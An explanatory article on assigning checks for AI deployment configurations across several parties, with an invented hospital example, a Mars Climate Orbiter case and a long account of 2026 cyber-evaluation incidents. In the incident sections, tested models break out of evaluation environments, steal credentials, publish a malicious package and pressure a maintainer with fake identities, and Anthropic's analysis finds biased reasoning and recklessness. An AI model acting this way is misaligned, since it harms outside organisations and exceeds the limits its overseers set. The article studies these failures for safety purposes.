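# Checking a Safety-Critical AI Deployment Configuration When Several Parties Each Check Part of It

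## What an AI deployment configuration contains and who checks it

An AI model is a file of numerical weights. Before anyone can use it, somebody has to load it on a server, give it instructions, connect it to other software and decide who may send it requests. The *deployment configuration* is the set of choices outside the weights that determine what the running system can do and which safeguards apply to it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes such settings at three levels (user, project and organisation) and notes that the same agent can run under different policies without any change to the model.

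An evaluation run also counts as a deployment, because a laboratory that tests a model before release still gives it a prompt, tools and a network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models under test broke into real organisations' systems over an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew was open. Even a small test has its configuration in more than one place. *Inspect Cyber*, the British AI Security Institute's open-source package for building cyber evaluations, uses one file for the evaluation and another for its infrastructure, so the prompt's description of the network may not match the actual network.

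A setting is *safety-critical* if a wrong value could cause serious harm or remove a safeguard. A *party* is any organisation or team that controls or checks part of the configuration. Two departments of one company are two parties if each checks only its own settings.

### The settings, and who sets and sees them

Most safety-critical settings fall into seven kinds. The table gives the usual pattern, and contracts change it.

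| Setting | Who usually sets it | Who can usually see the value in force |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer releases versions; the host or integrator picks one | Developer and host; other parties see a version name |
| System prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any user's text) | The integrator, or a customer that builds its own application | Its author; often not the organisation that buys a finished product |
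| Tools and permissions | The integrator, within rules from the user organisation | The integrator; the user organisation may see the tools but not their exact rights |
| Network access | The host and the integrator, each in part | Each sees its own part |
| Safety classifiers and their thresholds | The developer supplies the classifier; the integrator or user organisation may set the threshold | The developer knows the score scale; whoever set the threshold knows the threshold |
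| Logging and monitoring | Every party, for its own part | Each sees its own logs |
| List of users | The user organisation | The user organisation and the host's login service |

A version name may not identify exactly what is running. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for language-model applications, describes how providers update weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, while their customers alter prompts and reference documents. The system an inspector approves may therefore have changed a week later. The US National Security Agency (2024), in joint guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by others, recommends a full evaluation whenever the model version changes, but an organisation can do this only if it learns of the change.

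Who is responsible for the system prompt depends on what the customer bought. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, assigns responsibility for each part of an AI system in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). A customer that rents infrastructure or a managed platform is responsible for its own system prompt. If the customer buys a finished application, the application's developer is responsible for the prompt. The model provider is always responsible for built-in safety prompts. A hospital that buys a finished assistant may therefore have written none of the assistant's instructions.

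In some designs, network access has no single owner. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of running an AI agent into ten responsibilities, two of which together limit what the agent can reach: one controls traffic leaving the system, and the other isolates the tools. An engineer who reads only the firewall rules therefore misses the tool isolation. The list of permitted tools and addresses can also go out of date. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, an incomplete or outdated allow list can give an agent access beyond its intended privileges, and tools may act outside the boundary that monitoring covers.

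A safety classifier is a separate program that scores text for danger. Microsoft notes in its guidance on sharing responsibility for AI that a provider may hand a security control to the customer as a configuration option, which is how a classifier and its threshold come to have different owners. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a decision somebody must answer for, since it trades false alarms against missed errors. In their clinical example, a detector finds support in a medical guideline for three of an answer's four claims and scores the answer 0.75. The system sends the answer to a reviewer if the threshold is 0.85 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.70. These thresholds are meaningful only for scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

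Responsibility for logs and user lists is divided in a similar way. In Yu and colleagues' design, each part of the system produces evidence about its own operation, and a separate function combines this evidence. If nobody combines it, each party can have a log showing that its own part works without anyone having evidence about the whole system. CoSAI makes the user organisation accountable for identity and access, and the cloud provider responsible for the systems that implement them. The model provider is not involved, so it may not know who the users are.

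A settings file also does not necessarily show the value in force. In the layered arrangement that *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes, projects cannot override organisation-level rules, so a project file may grant a permission that an organisation-level rule denies.

### A hospital dose-checking assistant

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to check drug orders. When a doctor types an order, the model calls a dose calculator, which works out the dose from the patient's weight. The assistant compares this dose with the hospital's limit for that drug and warns the doctor if the dose is higher. As a second safeguard, a classifier scores every order for danger, and a pharmacist gets a message if the score is above the alert threshold.

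Four parties control this system. The developer supplies the model and the safety classifier. A cloud host serves them and delivers the messages. An integrator writes the prompt, connects the calculator and enters the alert threshold and the alert address. The hospital supplies the dose limits and the list of users, and draws up the staff rota.

A *joint condition* is a requirement that holds only if settings controlled by two or more parties agree. The assistant has three:

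1. The calculator and the limit table must use the same unit, micrograms or milligrams. The integrator controls the calculator and the hospital controls the table.
2. The alert threshold must fit the classifier's score scale, which could run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The developer fixes the scale and the integrator enters the threshold.
3. Alerts must reach someone on duty. The integrator enters the address, the host delivers to it, and the hospital decides who is at work.

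None of these is a property of any one part. Milligrams, for example, are a suitable unit for a calculator on its own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that security risks in agentic systems often come from interactions between components, and that analysing one component at a time is insufficient.

### Divided and duplicated checking

A *partial check* covers only some of the settings, or only some of the ways they can be wrong. Nearly every real check is partial, and people easily confuse two ways of combining partial checks. For example, four signatures on a launch form may mean that four people checked the same thing, or that each checked a different quarter of it.

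In *divided checking*, each party checks a different part of the configuration. An error gets through if no one checks the part that contains it, or if the only party checking that part misses it. In *duplicated checking*, two or more parties check the same part, so one can catch an error that another missed. But they may all miss an error for the same reason, and such an error is called a *common-cause error*. For example, two pharmacists who check the limit table against the same outdated drug handbook will both approve the same wrong limit.

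These two problems need different remedies. A third pharmacist with the same handbook is unlikely to catch the outdated limit, so a checker with another source is needed. Adding pharmacists who read the limit table won't reveal what unit the calculator returns; someone has to have the unit on their list of things to check. A *coverage table* sets the settings and joint conditions against the parties and shows who checks what and how, so a reader can tell whether a second source or a new check is missing.

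Duplicate checks also differ in what the second checker knows. A second check is an *independent check* if the checker has not seen or heard the first checker's answer, and a *primed check* if they have. For example, a second pharmacist who opens a file already ticked by a colleague is doing a primed check, even if the procedure calls it independent.

### Four ways to divide the work

When checking is divided **by component**, each party checks the parts it supplies. CoSAI's framework takes this approach, with "exactly one accountable party per component". In its example, an attacker tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the trick, the platform provider for isolation between customers, the application developer for input checks and access controls, and the deploying organisation for classifying the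 data and limiting what the chatbot can access. This makes ownership clear but doesn't cover agreement between components, and CoSAI observes that handoffs fail when no one has oversight of the whole. The framework's matrices have a row for integration security, and its implementation plan includes tests of coordination between vendors, but someone still has to think of specific requirements, such as "both files use micrograms", and write them down.

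Checks can be divided by stage, with separate groups checking the design, the build, the deployment and the running system. The six agencies arrange their advice this way, with design advice mainly for developers and deployment and operation advice mainly for vendors and operators. This division misses changes made after a stage has closed. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation reviews a purchasing agent's permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker later compromises a minor tool and inherits all of the purchasing agent's excess access. In the hospital, an update to the calculator could switch its output from micrograms to milligrams a month after a correct deployment check.

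Teams can divide the checks by type of hazard. A security team looks for intrusion, a privacy team for leaks, and a clinical team for dangerous advice. The agencies group agentic risks under five headings (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, accountability), but their purchasing scenario shows why such headings make poor boundaries between teams. A single incident in it involves excess permissions, a compromised tool and audit logs that look legitimate. This division is most likely to miss mundane errors. For example, a threshold on the wrong scale is neither an intrusion nor a leak, and the clinical team may assume that the security team is responsible for the classifier.

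Reviewers can divide the work **by sample**, with each reading different orders or transcripts. Every case has passed through the whole system, so a reviewer can catch a broken joint condition that a component check would miss. However, sampling can miss rare errors. If an error appears in a fraction *p* of cases, a random sample of *n* cases contains no example of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error in one order out of 200, a sample of 100 orders misses it about 61 percent of the time, and reviewers need roughly 600 orders to bring that below 5 percent. Sampling also has trouble detecting omissions. For example, a sample of the alert log can't include alerts that the system should have sent but didn't.

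### Four passes and three false conditions

Suppose the hospital project divides its checking by component. The calculator returns milligrams, but the limit table is in micrograms. The classifier scores from 0 to 1, but the integrator entered a threshold of 85 because the hospital asked for "85 percent". Alerts go to a pharmacy inbox that staff read only from 08:00 to 18:00.

| Party | What it checks | Result |
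|---|---|---|
| Developer | On a set of test orders the classifier gives dangerous orders high scores, all between 0 and 1 | Pass |
| Host | The approved model and classifier versions are running; a test message arrives at the alert address | Pass |
| Integrator | The calculator gives the right dose in milligrams on 50 worked cases; the threshold field holds the requested 85 | Pass |
| Hospital | Every limit matches the drug handbook, in micrograms; every user has the right role; the alert inbox belongs to the pharmacy | Pass |

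All of these results are correct. At 02:00 a doctor orders 2 milligrams of a drug, ten times its limit of 200 micrograms. The assistant compares 2 with 200 and shows no warning. The classifier scores the order 0.97, but no alert goes out because the alert threshold is 85, which no score on the classifier's scale can reach. If an alert had gone out, nobody would have read it for six hours.

The first two errors are dangerous because they suppress warnings, which makes them look the same as a night when nobody orders too much. The reverse errors would be noticed quickly. If the units were the other way round, the system would compare a safe dose of 100 micrograms with a limit of 0.2, and doctors would complain about false warnings on the first morning. A threshold of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 100 would also send the pharmacy far too many alerts. The errors can also hide one another. If the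 integrator corrects the threshold, the alert for the 02:00 order still goes unseen because it is sent to an unattended inbox.

An *end-to-end test* is a test of the assembled system under the conditions in which it will run. Here the staff would enter the excessive order at 02:00, for a fictitious patient, and see whether a warning appears and a pharmacist responds. The *accountable owner* is the one named person who answers for a condition being true, even if someone else checks it. This is narrower than CoSAI's accountable party, which can be a whole company. The chief pharmacist might own the unit condition while an engineer at the integrator compares the files.

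The last item is a *configuration record*, a versioned record of the values that were in force, who approved them and which runs used them. The National Security Agency and its partners recommend keeping configurations under version control, which preserves the files and their changes. A configuration record also links the values to particular runs. Without this record, the hospital may be unable to show what the threshold was on the night of the 02:00 order.

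## How an error passed several parties in the 2026 cyber evaluations

In 2026 a real joint condition failed much as the invented ones at the hospital did. Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI laboratories, supplied test environments whose machines could reach the internet, but the prompts told the models being tested that they had no internet access. The prompt and the network setting had to agree, and in Anthropic's case a different company controlled each. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and, according to later reports, Google broke into real organisations' systems.

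### The tests and what the models did

The incidents Anthropic and OpenAI describe happened in *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine and bring back a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular typically tells the model that it is in a safe test environment and should do whatever the goal requires. Some of the tasks are impossible, and for those Irregular scores the techniques the model tries. These tests therefore partly measure how persistently the model searches for other ways in.

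Laboratories also weaken safeguards for such tests because they want to know what the underlying model can do. Anthropic ran its models without the classifiers and monitoring used with the released versions, and wrote that this is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained. That left network isolation as the main barrier between the models and the outside world.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company, and it matched a real domain. The model's instructions contained this name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they targeted the real domain. Anthropic's model in this scenario, Claude Opus 4.7, did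 so in four runs. After having trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data.

Anthropic has disclosed three more incidents in environments that Irregular built. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, adds a January case from transcripts that the company's first search had missed. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its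 own target, tried eight times to leave the task without success, and then attacked a third party's machine.

The open connection is the more important of the two errors. The matching name explains only the Opus 4.7 incident, and even there it would have done no harm on a closed network, because the model couldn't have reached the domain. An open connection was enough for the other incidents.

The models reached the internet by more than one route. Opus 4.7's test machine had a direct connection, whereas Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the task. An engineer who tried to load a web page from the model's machine would have discovered the direct connection but might have missed the route that depended on credentials.

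### What each company controlled, checked and relied on

The following division of checks comes from the accounts that Anthropic, OpenAI (2026) and Irregular published. Where a company reported no check, someone may still have made one.

| Company | What it controlled | Checks it has reported making before the runs | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The evaluation prompt; the choice to run without the usual safeguards | None of the network | Irregular's environment having no internet access |
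| OpenAI | The model and its reduced safeguards | None of the network | Irregular's environment having no internet access |
| Irregular | The scenario, the company name, the machines and their network controls | A review of the name, which missed the real domain | The name being fictional and the network being closed |

For Meta and Google, press reports show little more than that each supplied the model under test.

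As with the milligrams in the hospital example, neither half of the failed condition was wrong on its own. An open network is correct for some tests, and Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet.

Anthropic also writes that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope or restricted where Claude could look for the flag. This is compatible with Irregular's remark that the instructions contained the target's internal addresses, because giving a model the target's address doesn't put other systems off limits.

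Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, but also writes that neither company was aware of the misconfiguration. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because if both companies believed the network was closed, they shared the same mistaken belief. The misunderstanding may have been about something else, such as which company would close the network or confirm that it was closed. Irregular's first lesson is that it and its customers need a clearer process for documenting each challenge's setup and assumptions. This suggests that poor documentation contributed, but Irregular does not say what the parties misunderstood.

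Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, was more specific on November 3. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, he said that the tests ran without configured isolation controls and that Irregular corrected this the same day. He also cited time pressures. His explanation identifies the wrong setting, but none of these accounts names a person or team, at any of the companies, responsible for verifying isolation.

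The public evidence is consistent with two different failures and does not show which happened. Perhaps isolation was on nobody's checklist because each company thought the other was responsible for it. A coverage table would have shown that gap. Or perhaps an engineer at Irregular was responsible for checking isolation and missed the error under time pressure. The table would then have looked complete, and only a second, independent check could have caught it.

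Two documents that might settle this had not appeared by early November 2026. The first is METR's report on its investigation. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic has agreed to give it access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. METR has since published other work on Anthropic, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August. A METR report of November 5 covers how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation into the hacking incidents. The second document is a white paper on safe evaluation practice, which Irregular promised in August and which,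 according to EconoTimes, still had no publication date.

### Why one error reached several laboratories

Anthropic began searching its transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed an unrelated incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and notified Irregular on July 27. Two days later Irregular notified OpenAI, whose model had also attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target. OpenAI says its model was also told that there was no internet access.

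In the next case, Meta's pre-release model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability during an evaluation in early July, accessed information and changed a website's database, EconoTimes reports. An Irregular spokesperson called the three laboratories' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

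The evidence for Google's case is second-hand but consistent. EconoTimes, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google confirmed a Gemini model had reached systems at three companies during a test Irregular ran in May. According to a more detailed press account that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, the model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. It ended each intrusion after determining that the systems belonged to a real company. This makes Google the fourth laboratory with an incident in an Irregular test, but these accounts don't establish that the same network control was missing.

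These incidents affected several laboratories because the laboratories shared a supplier. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls this a single point of failure in how laboratories test their most advanced models. If each customer takes the supplier's word that the network is closed, an open connection is a common-cause error, and extra customers, even large ones, don't help to catch it.

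Irregular's schedule left little time for anyone to inspect the evaluation environment. It runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours and often with different parameters. A customer would have had to inspect the environment within that window, and inspecting one experiment might not have covered the next. Time pressure doesn't fully explain the error, though. The known incidents run from January to July, and if they share a cause, the fault also persisted between engagements, when no 72-hour deadline applied.

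The attacks on real systems were also hard to find by reading transcripts. Irregular reports that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would miss every attack at least 90 percent of the time. Irregular writes that internet access was enabled in the environment, so the connection was probably also open in the many runs where the model never used it. An engineer could have found the open connection by testing for it in any affected run.

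### One issue or several incidents

Irregular says that all the disclosures from its customers "refer to the same underlying issue", that this issue began in a single evaluation scenario, and that the cases are not materially separate incidents. The claim about a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular may be using "scenario" more broadly, since it also writes that the problems arose in one of its evaluation sets, and a set can contain many scenarios.

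In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected the argument, saying that a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident. He is right. An engineer repairing the environment needs to know how many causes there were, but anyone who has to warn the victims or work out which test results are unreliable needs to know how many runs went wrong and whose systems they touched.

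Irregular has not published that second count. In early August it declined to tell The Record whether other clients had the same problem, and in a later post it mentioned "a handful" of cases without giving a total. An outsider can't calculate the count from the rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000, because Irregular does not say how many simulations it ran. Adding up the laboratories' own figures could count some victims twice. Anthropic counts four incidents in seven runs, but Irregular writes that different models attacked the same domain, so two laboratories may be describing the same victim.

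Irregular said it had shared little because its audit was still under way and it wanted to let its customers finish their own disclosures first. It wrote that it had timed its August post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents by then. Anthropic's fourth case and Google's three companies became public later, so the post did not cover everything that had happened in Irregular's tests.

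Woodward also found three explanations for the matching name in Irregular's post: human oversight, a domain too obscure for the initial review to find, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the designers have chosen a name. He described these as a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing, and said that only one could be the actual cause. The first two may be more closely related than he allows, since a hurried reviewer is more likely to miss an obscure domain. But his objection matters in practice, because one of Irregular's remedies, rechecking names before each run, directly addresses only the accident of timing. A recheck that repeats the original search could miss the same obscure domain.

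Some of the criticism is overstated. The Record reports that Irregular did not say whether anyone had notified the affected third parties, but the post says twice that they were notified. It gives no dates or names, though, and Woodward complained that an outside reader could not test any of its claims. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* also found few details of how Irregular had fixed the problem.

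The most useful missing fact for a customer may be whether its own runs used the wrong setting. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* raises the question of whether an evaluator that discovers the error three months later can tell the customer this. The evaluator can do so only if it has kept a configuration record.

### A British test with intended internet access

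The British AI Security Institute (AISI) had a comparable incident in July 2026. It tested seven models in 122 runs on two *cyber ranges*, or simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately allowed internet access, so that the agents would have what a capable human attacker has, and deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it noted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

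An engineer who compared AISI's network with its specification would have passed it, because the limit on how agents could use the internet was never written down. AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, and its staff assumed that agents would use it only for that. The network's controls did not enforce this limit. OpenAI reports that AISI's prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but gave no explicit instructions on how they could use the open internet.

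The missing rule was one of several weaknesses. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the task prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the task only by exceeding its scope. AISI adds that this does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with the correct instructions did the same. AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

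AISI designed the evaluation and ran it on its own research systems, whereas the Irregular tests split this work between companies. Having all the settings within one organisation did not make them agree, but it may have helped with the response. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on July 28, three days after the evaluation began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. By contrast, Anthropic's January incident in an Irregular environment went unnoticed until August. However, AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

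AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work, after tightening its internet controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs evaluations. It also intended to commission a review from METR.

### Faults in the models' own reasoning

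In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, meaning the fault lay mainly in the software and procedures around the model. The models had been told there was no internet, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to take real systems for simulated ones.

In the September assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's written reasoning. It now attributes two faults to the models. One is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

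The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs were probably signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1 percent. The model could evidently recognise the signs in isolation but rarely did so during the task.

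The researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing its malicious package, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue from there. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at around 45 percent. Stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of those continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

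In a third experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. This gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's view in July that Claude would likely never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained the scope, though a reminder in the middle of an attack is a harder test than an instruction at the start. Anthropic also cautions that edited transcripts don't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and that it relied heavily on AI models to classify the results.

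Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the test network and had the right name. The two configuration errors gave it both reasons for this assumption. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The open connection made the attacks possible, but the model's behaviour also affected how far each one went. Gemini reportedly stopped at all three companies once it determined they were real. Anthropic's research model stopped too, but when the researchers restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. A model that stops once may not stop the next time, so relying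 on it to stop is a poor substitute for a closed network.

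## Listing the settings and giving every check an owner

A coverage table shows, before a run starts, whether anyone has the job of verifying a condition such as the closed network in the Irregular tests. To build one, the parties work in this order:

1. They write down the harms that the configuration has to prevent.
2. For each harm, they list the settings and joint conditions that prevent it.
3. For each setting or joint condition, they record who sets it, who checks it and by what method, and who is its accountable owner.
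4. They look for empty cells.

Which settings staff list depends on where they start. Staff who start from a list of components tend to write "calculator: correct" and "limit table: correct", which were both true at the hospital. If they start from the harm that a patient gets ten times the right dose and nobody sees a warning, they have to work out what produces a warning. The assistant compares a dose with a limit, and the comparison works only if both numbers are in the same unit, so the unit gets onto the list.

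Engineers use a formal version of this method called a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a harm back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found no fault tree or other advance analysis of what could go wrong with the lost spacecraft. The board recommended one for the sister mission, Mars Polar Lander, even though that spacecraft was due to land about three weeks later. It also suggested bringing in an outside facilitator, for example from the nuclear industry, if the team lacked the expertise.

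The National Security Agency and its partners advise organisations to require a threat model from an AI system's main developer. The threat model is a good place to find harms for the first step, but it mainly covers what an attacker might do, and harm can also come from mistakes such as a setting entered in the wrong unit.

The table should include the method of each check because two people can both say they "checked the threshold" and mean different things. One may have read the number in the field, and the other may have compared it with the classifier's score scale. Only the second check could have caught the hospital's error.

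### The hospital's coverage table

The table below shows the hospital project after all four parties had passed their own parts, with owners added for the rows that somebody checked.

| Harm | What has to be true | Developer | Host | Integrator | Hospital | Accountable owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning of an overdose | The calculator gives the right dose | | | Sets; checks 50 worked cases | | Integrator's lead engineer |
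| | The limits are right | | | | Sets; compares with the drug handbook | Chief pharmacist |
| | The calculator and the limits use the same unit | | | Sets the calculator's unit | Sets the table's unit | **Nobody** |
| No alert to a pharmacist | The approved classifier is running | Releases it | Sets; checks the version | | | Host's operations manager |
| | The classifier gives dangerous orders high scores | Sets; tries test orders | | | | Developer's safety lead |
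| | The threshold field holds the requested value | | | Sets; reads the field | Requests the value | Integrator's lead engineer |
| | The threshold fits the score scale | Sets the scale | | Sets the threshold | | **Nobody** |
| Nobody acts on an alert | Messages arrive at the pharmacy's inbox | | Sends a test message | Sets the address | Confirms whose inbox it is | Host's operations manager |
| | Someone on duty reads the alerts | | Delivers them | Sets the address | Sets the rota | **Nobody** |
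| The wrong person places an order | Every user has the right role | | | | Sets; checks the roles | Hospital's IT manager |

Most of the empty cells are harmless. A cloud host, for example, has no reason to check drug limits. A gap is a row with no check or no owner. In all three rows that nobody owns, two or more parties choose settings and none of them checks whether the settings agree.

Filling these rows takes little work. An engineer at the integrator compares the units in the two files, and the chief pharmacist owns that condition. The developer states the score scale in writing, the same engineer checks the threshold against it, and the integrator's lead engineer owns the condition. A pharmacy manager checks the alert address against the rota for every hour of the week, and the chief pharmacist owns that condition too.

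A filled row shows only that a check has an owner, who may still skip it or do it badly. The table also lists only the conditions somebody thought of, and joint conditions are the hardest to think of.

### Why joint conditions get missed

Each party knows its own settings, so the work of listing them grows in proportion to the number of parties. The number of pairs of parties that might have to agree on something grows faster, because *n* parties form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Going from four parties to eight doubles the number of lists but raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28.

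The problem is even larger than this, because some conditions, such as the one about the hospital's alerts, involve three parties. Four parties can form 4 groups of three, and eight can form 56.

Many pairs of parties have no settings that need to agree. At the hospital, none of the three joint conditions involves only the developer and the hospital, or only the developer and the host. Someone still has to ask each pair which of their settings have to agree to find this out. A project manager can meet with six pairs to do this, but meeting with 28 is a substantial job that usually isn't assigned to anyone.

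Asking people directly about joint conditions also works poorly, because an engineer may not know what the other parties have done. It is easier for each party to list what it guarantees to the others and, separately, what it assumes about them. Someone then checks that every assumption matches another party's guarantee.

| Assumption | Who makes it | Closest guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
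| The limits are in milligrams, like the calculator's doses | Integrator | Hospital: the limits match the handbook, in micrograms | They conflict |
| Scores run from 0 to 100 | Integrator | Developer: scores lie between 0 and 1 | They conflict |
| Someone reads the alert inbox at any hour | Integrator | Hospital: pharmacy staff read it from 08:00 to 18:00 | The guarantee covers 10 hours of 24 |
| The model version will not change without notice | Hospital | None | Nobody has promised this |

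The last row wasn't among the three joint conditions. It appears only because the hospital had to write down its assumptions. Any unmatched assumption needs a guarantee or a design change, although a guarantee that nobody relies on can stay unmatched without harm.

People don't notice many of their own assumptions, so this method can miss them. The person collecting the lists can help by asking specific questions. For every number that one party passes to another, they can ask what unit and scale it has. For every message, they can ask who receives it and at what hours. For every protective control, they can ask who switched it on and how anyone knows that it is on. In the 2026 cyber evaluations, the question about protective controls would have applied to the closed network.

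### Mars Climate Orbiter

An assumption can match a written guarantee and still be false if the party that gave the guarantee did not keep it. NASA lost a spacecraft this way in 1999.

The contractor Lockheed Martin Astronautics built Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, and ran its day-to-day operations, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired its thrusters so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Ground software calculated the size of the push and put it in a file, which the navigators used to work out where the spacecraft was.

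A written interface specification required the file to be in newton-seconds, the metric unit, but the software used pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. The firings also came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the spacecraft's single solar array.

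The individual errors were small, but they added up over nine months. The last planned course correction was meant to take the spacecraft past Mars at 226 km above the surface on its first approach. It could survive no lower than 80 km, and NASA's later reconstruction put its actual altitude at 57 km.

The navigators' assumption was reasonable. They expected metric data because the specification required metric data. The missing piece was a check that the file obeyed the specification, and the board listed several places where such a check should have been:

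- The people who developed and tested the software did not use the specification properly.
- No end-to-end test of the software appears to have taken place.
- The board could not establish that anyone had independently verified the ground software.
- Engineers had either not completed the verification of specific interfaces between ground systems or had done it with too little rigour.

The error could also have been caught during the flight. The spacecraft's onboard software did the same calculation in the correct unit and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error. Formatting faults made the ground files unusable for the first four months. The navigators got usable files in April 1999, and within about a week they could see that something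 was wrong with the data. They tried to resolve it by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting problems. They consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies on September 27, four days after the loss, and the wrong unit was discovered two days later.

Nobody was responsible for checking that the file matched the specification. The board wrote that a mission assurance manager could have made sure the file met its requirements, but the operations project had none. The operations navigators joined shortly before launch, too late to take part in testing the ground software or in the design reviews.

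The board named the wrong unit as the root cause, which follows from NASA's definition of a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain that someone could have controlled. Before the investigation, NASA had said that the problem was not the error but the failure of systems engineering and of the "checks and balances in our processes to detect the error" (SpaceRef, *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*). This earlier view is more useful to someone who arranges checks, because programmers will keep confusing units and a project has to be able to survive such mistakes.

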